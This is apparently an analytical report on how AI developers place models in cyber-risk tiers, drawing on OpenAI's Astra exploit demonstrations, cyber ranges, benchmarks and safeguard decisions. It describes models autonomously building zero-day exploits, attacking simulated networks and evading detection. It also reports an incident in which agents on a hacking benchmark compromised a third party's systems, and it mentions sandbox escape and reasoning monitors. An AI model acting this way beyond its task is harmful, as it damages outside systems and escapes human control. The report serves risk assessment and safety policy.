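In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws. After 29 hours it had a working exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox, the barrier that normally confines hostile web content. OpenAI's experts then found that the tested build lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

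The second target was a kernel in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the latest source code and developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, the exploit combined multiple flaws, while OpenAI's system card mentions only one. Either version would be a working zero-day exploit, though an attacker would already need access to the machine to use it.

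Afterwards, Astra wrote vulnerability reports and patches at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI disclosed the flaws to the maintainers. OpenAI withheld the product names, the detailed configurations and how the exploits work, because some systems may still be unpatched.

These results separate Astra from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, much more clearly than SEC-bench Pro does. Astra carried out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Sol could find flaws and build pieces of exploits but could not complete such attacks, which is why OpenAI had placed it below Critical.

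The condition also requires no human intervention, and the browser test comes close to meeting this. The experts intervened once, telling Astra to move to the stable release. That changed the target without telling Astra how to attack it, so it was probably no more help than a customer gives by clarifying an order. But the experts determined that the first build was too weak, and an unsupervised Astra might have stopped there and reported success.

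Astra also had the source code of both targets, which many real attackers would not have, at least for commercial products. SRE-Bench suggests that Astra could do much of the same analysis on compiled programs, but it doesn't show that Astra could then find and exploit a zero-day in one.

### From two targets to "many"

These results fit most of the first condition well. The exploits worked, the flaws were previously unknown, and browsers and kernels are critical systems by any reasonable definition. "All severity levels" is harder to check, but a flaw that allows a full browser compromise is about as severe as a browser flaw can be, and a model that can exploit one can presumably exploit milder ones.

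The evidence is weakest on "many", because OpenAI describes only two targets. OpenAI chose these targets, but even if they had been a random sample of hardened critical systems, two successes out of two would show with 95% confidence only that Astra succeeds on more than about 22% of such systems (0.22² ≈ 0.05). OpenAI also writes that the software it tested "included" a browser and a kernel, so Astra may have failed on other targets, which would lower its success rate. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of targets it tried, without naming them.

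But "many" refers to a number of systems, not a proportion, and 22% of the world's hardened critical systems would be a very large number. Browsers and kernels are also unusually difficult targets, because their makers employ large security teams and pay outsiders to report flaws. A model that can break into them should therefore be able to break into plenty of less protected systems.

That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that skill carries over from one kind of software to another. Browsers and kernels are among the most heavily studied programs, and Astra could have learned from years of public research on how to attack them. A power-station controller may have weaker defences but still be harder for Astra to attack, because so little about it is public. The other tests only partly check this assumption. The two extra V8 zero-days are also in browser software, Sandbox Bench covers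 less hardened targets, and Irregular, which tested Astra on a much wider range of products, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

The evidence therefore shows that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for some hardened critical systems by itself. It can plausibly do so for many, though this is an extrapolation from difficult cases. This evidence is probably enough for choosing safeguards, because a developer that waited for 20 such demonstrations would leave a dangerous model under the wrong safeguards in the meantime.

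### Whole attacks on a network

OpenAI's own September tests provide much less evidence on the second condition. Astra's browser attack ended once Astra could run commands on one computer. Someone attacking a company would still have to move from that computer, usually through several others, to reach whatever they wanted to steal or damage.

Better evidence came three months later from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which simulates a company network. Designers of cyber ranges often plant a route for the attacker to find, but the institute planted none and reviewed the design's security as a real company might. GPT-6 Astra, the model from September, completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes'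 *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

This fits the second condition fairly closely, because the models had to work out a route and follow it to the end without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also cautions that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters most, because avoiding detection is a large part of attacking a real company and Astra was much weaker at evasion than at other skills in Irregular's tests.

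Zero Energy is also now saturated. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The test can no longer show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better attacker than GPT-6 Astra. But it can still help show that a tier has been reached, because the task resembles the ability that the tier describes. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. All twelve runs used the same network, so they provide no such figure for others.

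OpenAI has continued to assess newer models against the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section on the evaluations that inform this assessment, separate from its other cyber tests. If those evaluations include Zero Energy or SRE-Bench, these two tests can confirm only that a new model still has the abilities that Astra had.

### What live testing costs

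A live finding is hard to reuse as a test. OpenAI has to disclose each flaw so that the maintainers can fix it, and once they do, the attack no longer works on the current version. Testers could give the next model the old version, but once the flaw is public, that model may have learned about it in training and could then succeed from memory. The refreshed ExploitBench has the same weakness, because its 20 flaws are new only to models whose training data ends before the summer of 2026.

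Testing a later model on the current version creates a different problem. That version no longer contains the flaws that Astra found, and its makers may have added defences in response, so the later model could fail because the target has improved. Live tests are therefore a poor measure of progress, even when each success is convincing by itself.

Results also depend heavily on the target. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, averaged 5.33 out of 6 on a set of unprotected SRE-Bench programs and 0.32 once the designers had added their protections. Astra's average fell by only 0.10 points. In OpenAI's browser test, the differences between the first build and the stable release added 12 hours to Astra's work, and they might have made a weaker model fail. A claim that a model can break "a hardened browser" therefore means little unless someone has checked which protections were on.

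Results also depend on the test setup. Sol's score on SRE-Bench rose from 5.8% at medium reasoning effort to 55.8% at the maximum. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders that urged models to keep going, the number of flaws from which GPT-5.5 could build a basic exploit component rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares, on the same benchmark, agents that stop when they choose with agents that have to continue from a summary of their work. This dependence on setup is tolerable when ruling a tier in, because one success is enough, provided that an attacker could plausibly have the same setup. It is a bigger problem when comparing models or drawing any conclusion from failure.

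Tests this difficult are also expensive and risky. The part of the SRE-Bench study that ran without safeguards or budget limits used about $566,000 worth of computing. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the test environment offline, partly to make escape harder. But the browser and kernel tests gave Astra web access, so OpenAI had to rely on supervision.

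Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. They do not know which browser or kernel OpenAI used, and the public version of Astra refuses to write exploits. Even on SRE-Bench, which contains no exploitation tasks, the public version refused so often that Spence and colleagues could grade only 181 of its 262 runs. The designers keep SRE-Bench's programs private to prevent contamination, but they run the test for researchers who ask. The maintainers who received OpenAI's reports are best placed to confirm the browser and kernel results, since they can run the exploits against their own products.

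## Arguing that a tier has not been reached

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. But the top tiers require a lot, and the best argument that a model hasn't reached them relies on this. For example, each of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical takes a long chain of steps. If a developer can find one necessary step that its model reliably fails, the model can't complete the chain, however many older tests it has saturated. The developer can therefore rule out the tier without measuring the model's ability precisely, as long as it finds a task that any model in the tier could do and its own can't.

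### The inability argument

Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what a complete one for hacking would look like. They begin with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it down until each part is specific enough to test:

1. **Risk model.** The developer picks an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer should start with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder.
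2. **Proxy task.** The developer chooses tasks that are practical to run and that track the real ability. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer also sets a pass mark, ideally by measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same puzzles.
3. **Test setting.** The developer decides whether to run the tasks automatically, with a human overseeing the model, or as a trial with human participants. It also has to show that the testers drew out the model's best performance.
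4. **Result.** The model scores below the pass mark in every setting.
5. **Conclusion.** The model can't give attackers the help described in the risk model.

The argument that a model has not reached a tier depends mostly on substituting a proxy task for a real ability. Its two premises are that a model with the ability would pass the proxy task and that this model did not pass it.

Saturation removes the second premise. Even if the puzzles still track real hacking and the testers did everything right, the model passes at step 4, so the conclusion no longer follows. Goemans and colleagues suggested drawing the template's puzzles from collections such as Cybench, which Anthropic's models have since saturated.

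The developer can switch to a harder proxy task, but then has to defend the first premise again. That premise gets weaker as the task gets harder, because a model could have the ability that defines the tier and still fail a task that requires much more.

Google's alert thresholds amount to an inability argument with an easier task. A model that hasn't reached the alert threshold has almost certainly not reached the cyber level above it. But models pass easier tasks sooner, and Google's staff must then judge the remaining distance to that level in some other way. Raising the alert threshold restores the argument only if they have a test for the new threshold and the model fails it.

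The template also has a gap, because these steps apply only to conventional attacks and "novel strategies" for attack make up half of OpenAI's definition of Critical. Goemans and colleagues think developers may be unable to foresee new forms of attack, and therefore to test for them, so they propose monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. If they are right, no set of tests can fully rule out that half of the definition.

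### How OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used inability arguments twice in 2026, for GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and placed both models at High and below Critical. Designating a model High takes less evidence than ruling out Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the High designation as a conservative deployment posture that early warning signs can trigger. To keep a model below Critical, OpenAI had to point to something the model couldn't do.

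OpenAI's older tests were little help in showing that GPT-5.5 had not reached the higher risk tier. GPT-5.5 had saturated the capture-the-flag set, and it passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The model needed only one success in 16 trials to pass a scenario. The one scenario it failed required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key.

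OpenAI relied mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP. The model received a large computing budget and the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers. It could pursue many lines of research in parallel for days. OpenAI's checking system counted a crash only as a lead. For stronger credit, the model had to produce an attack that the system could reproduce and confirm.

GPT-5.5 found credible flaws in hardened targets and sometimes gained partial control of the program, but it never built a complete working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports nearly the same outcome for Sol, and lists VulnLMP as the only test for the Critical threshold. Sol got further with one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to use to crash the program. According to OpenAI, both models searched widely enough but struggled to judge which leads deserved serious effort and to turn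 crashes into control. An OpenAI announcement names Chromium and Firefox as the browsers on which Sol failed.

This is a good inability argument in several respects. The task is so close to the tier's definition that it is hard to dispute the first premise, that a model able to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems should have managed it in at least one of these. The models also failed even though people supervised and redirected the research campaigns. A diagnosed weakness is better evidence than a zero result alone, because it explains why the model stopped where it did.

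However, the system cards don't say how many projects OpenAI tested or how many times it ran each one. If it tried ten projects once each and every attempt failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. VulnLMP also covers only the zero-day half of the definition. For the other half, whole attacks, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 was below Critical because it had limited success with new flaws. That inference is weak, since an attacker can instead get through a network using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, as several of OpenAI's own range scenarios require.

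OpenAI summarises more direct evidence on whole attacks from the AI Security Institute. Sol completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never finished Doing Life, another simulated attack, in which every machine has antivirus software, but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences, once it had access and instructions. Because Sol came within two steps of finishing Doing Life, its failure to finish is weak evidence that the next tier is far away.

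Sol could also exploit some previously unknown flaws in real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one in a widely used database server that let Sol run commands on the machine from a restricted, read-only account. Another let a malicious app read and change other apps' files on fully updated phones. Irregular still saw "clear limitations against hardened targets". OpenAI's placement of Sol therefore depends on how strictly it interprets "hardened", "many" and "all severity levels", and a more cautious company could have reached a different answer from the same results.

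Later evidence has mostly supported OpenAI's decision to place Sol below Critical, since Sol failed every run of the institute's Zero Energy range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain Sol's failure. This result is about as good a check as such an argument can get, because OpenAI made its decision months earlier without knowing how Sol would do on the range.

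But the argument did not carry over to the next model. OpenAI published Sol's system card on 9 July, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. It then replaced VulnLMP with newer automated tests and expert-led assessments. OpenAI gives no VulnLMP result for Astra, so outsiders can't see how a model that might have reached Critical would have scored. By November, OpenAI had placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the Critical tier, according to a passage of its system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

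### FrontierCyber

A developer that wants to rule out a tier for longer needs a test with plenty of tasks that current models fail. *FrontierCyber* describes one that Irregular built. Each challenge gives the model a real product, such as a phone, a router or a database, and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or tell the model where to look. Every model starts from the same position with the same tools, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it can reach only by breaking in.

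Irregular also looks for partial success. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

Nobody knows how hard a challenge is, because nobody knows beforehand how to break in. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system, how closely experts have already examined its code, the strength of its defences and the likely number of steps. It sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and later compares its predictions with the results. The two left-hand columns of results come from an earlier version of the test than the two right-hand columns.

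| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5 (earlier) | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier) | GPT-5.6 Sol (later) | Astra (later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber, but it still failed 140. The benchmark is therefore far from saturated.

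Irregular warns against comparing results across versions or dates, and Sol's two columns show why. Sol solved 10% of the earlier version and 15% of the later one, and its success rate on Hard challenges rose from 6% to 17%. Real products change, as does public knowledge about them. In one challenge, Sol had to escape from a sandboxed program whose developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol noticed the fix, guessed that the installed version still had the flaw, and finished the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. If Irregular had started the test two hours earlier, Sol would have had no fix to read when it began.

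### What seven failures show

The Elite band has the most headroom, since no OpenAI model in the table has solved any of its challenges. But Astra's result there is only seven failures. Even if the challenges are independent and Astra had one trial at each, seven failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 35% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). An attacker who could break into a third of the hardest targets would be extremely dangerous. Bringing the upper limit on the success rate below 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

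Seven failures might still be enough to place a model below the tier, depending on how often models in the tier would solve Elite challenges. Suppose again that a developer starts with a 30% chance that its model is in the tier, and that models below the tier never solve an Elite challenge. If models in the tier would solve half of the challenges, seven failures cut the developer's estimate to 0.3%. If they would solve one in five, the estimate falls to 8%. If they would solve only one in twenty, it falls to 23%.

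For Critical, the September results help to show which of these is closest. OpenAI has placed Astra in the tier, and Astra solved no Elite challenges. Unless OpenAI is wrong about Astra, a model can be Critical and score zero on this band, so the first premise of the inability argument looks false for these tasks. A developer that had relied on them would have placed Astra too low. (The conditions also differed, since Irregular's tests had no public internet access and OpenAI's browser and kernel tests did.)

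The Elite band would work better for a threshold above Critical. The EU Code requires only some tier that the model has not reached, and a developer could define one as the ability to solve most challenges of this kind. Astra's seven failures in seven rule out that ability at 95% confidence, under the same assumptions. This may be the strongest argument that a tier can still be shown to be unreached, because evaluators who use real products as targets can keep finding tasks that models fail. However, the resulting tier might not correspond to a danger that needs its own safeguards.

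### Predicted and true difficulty

Any such tier would depend on Irregular's difficulty labels, and Astra's results raise doubts about them. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. Chance could explain this, because the nine-point gap would be little more than one standard error if each difficulty level had about as many challenges as in the earlier version. Sol also did slightly better on Hard than on Medium, but this is weak confirmation because it faced the same challenges.

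The labels give some information about difficulty. Astra did far better on Easy challenges than on any others, and in the earlier version both GPT-5.5 and Sol did worse on Hard than on Medium. But the labels are rough, perhaps in part because Irregular predicts difficulty partly from what makes a target hard for people. Code that experts have studied for years has fewer easy flaws left, but a model may also have learned more about it in training. Forecasts can also err in the other direction. For example, the AI Security Institute expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

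The Elite label is the hardest to check, because there are no successes to compare with the prediction. Some of these challenges may not have a solution, in which case every model will fail. Designers who plant a flaw know that there is a way in and roughly how hard it is. Irregular acknowledges that it gave up this knowledge for realism, and answers that a large set of challenges evens out the errors in individual predictions. That is a reasonable defence of the 226 challenges as a whole, but it doesn't help much with a band of seven challenges.

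### Steps that models still fail

Instead of looking for a harder target, a developer could use Irregular's other two tests to look for a part of the attack where the model is weak. Until recently, models scored far below the maximum on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. When Irregular announced its scenario tests, no model it had tried could solve any of them. GPT-5.4 later averaged 9% on CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.5 26% and Sol 27%. Astra averaged 59% and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. A developer could have cited this test to argue that GPT-5.4 couldn't reliably run an attack, but that would be hard to argue for Astra.

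The 22 Atomic Challenges show a more persistent weakness in evasion, which means avoiding security and monitoring tools. They also cover network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular reports that Astra averaged 100% in those two areas but only 52% in evasion. Sol averaged 51% in evasion in the same round and 56% in an earlier one, and GPT-5.5 averaged 54%. So evasion has stayed flat across three models while most other hacking skills improved. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, whereas both older models had solved all 22 in earlier testing.

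The flat evasion scores probably reflect a real weakness. The older models solved every task at some point, so if the tasks have not changed, impossible tasks can't explain the scores. A tier that required a model to stay hidden from active defenders throughout an attack could plausibly be one that Astra has not reached.

Difficulty evading detection would not be a safe basis for ruling out a tier, though. A model that evades detection about half the time is unreliable rather than incapable, and an attacker with many possible victims can be caught at some and still succeed at others. GPT-5.5 also passed a scenario in OpenAI's cyber range that required it to discover the network's detection rules and work around them, although one success in 16 trials was enough to pass. OpenAI's definition of Critical also doesn't mention detection. A developer could use this weakness to rule out a tier only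 if the tier required reliable evasion and the developer had tested the model against defenders who were actually trying to stop it.

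## Treating a tier as reached when it cannot be ruled out

A developer often has to choose safeguards before it knows which tier its model is in. Demonstrations like those OpenAI ran on Astra take weeks to prepare and check, and a failed one may not show which tier the model is in. The cautious option is to apply the higher tier's safeguards straight away and remove them only if later evidence shows that the model doesn't need them.

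The case for caution is that wrongly treating a tier as reached is much easier to correct than wrongly treating it as unreached. A developer that restricts a harmless model loses time and money, but it can lift the restrictions as soon as it learns more. If it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, it can withdraw the model later but can't undo any attacks the model has already enabled. Tests are also more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it, which is why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

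In the same document, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. It offers this as an example of a safety margin, which the EU Code also requires. But the sentence describes OpenAI's past practice and doesn't commit it to doing the same next time. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter because, as Anthropic explained at the time, it required the higher standard unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

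### From Opus 4 to Astra

Anthropic set the precedent in May 2025, when it applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. ASL-3 was required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic added classifiers that blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights.

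Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary, and to get practice at running them. It also noticed that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has reached it. A developer that waits for a firm answer will therefore wait longest when the danger is most plausible. Even with this precaution, Anthropic's policy still required it to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4.

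OpenAI first did the same for hacking on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI measured these skills with capture-the-flag puzzles, a cyber range and CVE-Bench, and set a "canary threshold" on each test. Every earlier model had missed at least one threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that tier.

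This was a sensible way to use tests that could rule High out but could not confirm it, but the evidence was mixed. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, the score rose only from 87% to 90% with the new model, a difference of about one task in 34 that could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on capture-the-flag. The clearest improvement was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. But it solved none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. A developer that required proof that the model had reached High could have defended leaving it below that tier.

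The label soon led to a dispute about which safeguards it required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group argued that a High model needed special safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies.

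OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the watchdog some support. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the requirements for High, and mentions long-range autonomy only in the accompanying description of the risk. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI assumed that the model might have High hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, but was less cautious about autonomy, where it accepted proxy tests and expert judgement as enough to conclude that the model lacked it. Precaution about one ability protects less than it seems to if some of the safeguards also depend on a second ability that the developer treats less cautiously.

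Six months later, OpenAI faced the same decision about Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations and expert assessments of Astra had left it unable to rule out the tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was not yet a classification. OpenAI nevertheless took or promised several measures:

- It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.
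- It began moving work with its more capable models into isolated environments, with restricted access to networks and tools.
- It strengthened the encryption and protection of model weights.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team that can interrupt it.
- It promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

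Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to halt further development if a model reached Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its response to the provisional label was narrower, and work on Astra that met the new requirements continued.

OpenAI also slowed its training, partly because of the label and partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. At that point, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Its September announcement links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident.

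### How likely the tier has to be

A developer that uses a "cannot rule out" rule needs to decide how likely it must be that a model has reached a tier before the developer acts. Nobody can reduce the probability of a missed ability to zero, so taking the phrase literally would mean putting every model in the top tier.

Let p be the probability that the model has reached the tier. Let L be the expected loss if it has and the developer leaves out the safeguards, and let C be the cost of the safeguards if it has not. Leaving them out has an expected cost of pL, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The developer should therefore apply them when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives:

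p > C / (C + L)

| Loss from a missed tier, compared with the cost of needless safeguards | Treat the tier as reached when its probability is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

L is an average over everything that might happen, so it is much smaller than the worst-case loss. For example, the Preparedness Framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as severe harm. If an unprotected model in the tier had a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, L would be $20 billion. If C, the cost of needless safeguards, were $1 billion, L would be 20 times C, and the developer should act once the probability that the model is in the tier reaches about 5%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, the developer should count only half of L, which raises the threshold to about 9%.

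The rule still needs a value for p, and a saturated test doesn't supply one. In the earlier example, full marks multiply the odds that the model is in the tier by only 1.1 (0.99 / 0.90). If the developer acts at 5% (more exactly, 4.8%), this result changes its decision only if its estimate before the test was between about 4.3% and 4.8%. A developer would still leave the safeguards out if its estimate started at 2%, and would have applied them anyway at 30%.

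Even a hard test may not lower the probability enough. In the earlier examples, a failed demonstration left the developer's estimate at 18%, and seven failures on Irregular's Elite challenges left it at 0.3% or 8%, depending on how many such challenges models in the tier would solve. With a threshold of 5%, the developer would remove the safeguards at 0.3% and keep them at 8%, even though the test result is the same. These calculations also start from an estimate of 30%, which has to come from another source, such as expert judgement or the pace of earlier progress.

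OpenAI uses canary thresholds instead of stating a probability. It sets a score for each test, and a model that reaches every score gets the label. This is practical, and outsiders can check it if they know the scores. But in August, OpenAI announced only that Astra's performance was "strong enough" that it could not rule out Critical. The announcement gave no canary thresholds for that tier, so outsiders can't tell how small a chance would have been enough to treat it as reached.

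### What caution costs

Astra's release came some weeks late. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had paused everything after the Hugging Face incident and then taken extra time to make the launch safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

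OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group, including the US government, access to its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had by then determined that Astra was Critical, so the safeguards were not needless, but they give a rough idea of the burden of a false alarm. If the later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have spent 25 days under unnecessary restrictions, plus the time needed to lift them.

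The restrictions that come with a higher tier also hinder security teams, because defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. For example, they may write a proof-of-concept exploit to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently to fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed only 2.4% of these tasks with standard access, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Vetting can therefore remove most of the obstacle, but only for people OpenAI admits. The Critical label itself seems to have made little difference to everyone else, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High, completed 5% of the same tasks with standard access.

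OpenAI warned that its monitors might also slow or stop other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes milder safeguards in February, when automated monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect only a very small share of traffic.

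Critics can also object that a label loses its meaning if every model gets it. OpenAI has extended High to more of its models. After GPT-5.3-Codex, it applied High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, and by late September it was treating even GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest new model, as High. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since all these models may have the ability, and the label is mainly used to select safeguards rather than to rank models. Developers also don't extend this caution to every new model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, launched alongside Opus 4, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Sol and Luna at High after placing Astra in Critical.

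A more serious problem is that people mistake a precautionary label for a finding. Nolan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to hit High, although OpenAI said in the system card that it could not be certain the model had reached that tier. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, two weeks before OpenAI said so. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards may be identical, but other developers and regulators can learn what the model can do only from a finding. Developers could avoid the confusion by publishing both the tier whose safeguards they apply and the highest tier they have confirmed.

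Caution could also give a developer an excuse to stop measuring. Once it has accepted the safeguards, further tests cost money and may not change anything. OpenAI did keep testing Astra, and replaced the provisional label with a determination in less than four weeks. But the restrictions were expensive and held up a major release, so OpenAI had a strong reason to find out whether they were necessary. A developer has less reason to investigate when it already has the safeguards in place from an earlier model, as OpenAI now does for High.

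Developers are probably most tempted to stop testing at the top of the scale. Anthropic had to keep testing Opus 4 against ASL-4, but OpenAI has no cyber tier above Critical to rule out. A developer that treats its top tier as reached can choose cautious safeguards without knowing exactly how capable its model is, but it still won't have the unreached tier that the EU Code requires.

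## Estimating the tier from trends and incidents

The 30% starting estimate in the calculations above cannot come from a saturated test. The pace of earlier progress and the real-world attacks that models have already carried out can help set it.

There is a good case for relying on such evidence. Developers almost never have only one test, and a perfect score on one matters less if the same model scored 40% on another. Progress has also been regular enough that developers can roughly predict a new model's performance before testing it. And when a model breaks into a real company, the incident is direct evidence of its hacking ability, so there is no need to argue that a test resembles real hacking.

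### One index from many tests

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. It used the item-response formula described earlier, but with each test's overall score instead of results on single tasks. The calculation estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

Suppose model A scores 50% on a medium test and model B scores 90%. If the test has a slope of 1, B is about 2.2 units more able than A. On a hard test with the same slope, B scores 40% and model C scores 70%, which puts C about 1.25 units above B. C is therefore about 3.45 units above A, even though A and C have no test in common. If C also got full marks on the medium test, its estimate would barely change, because the estimate is already determined by the hard test.

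Epoch AI also allowed for tasks that nobody can solve. It treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, because the test's designers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws let an attacker run code. That maximum is rough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) at least once, though the grader didn't check that they had used the intended flaw. The exact maximum matters little here, because Epoch AI got similar results with any value of 50% or more.

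The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

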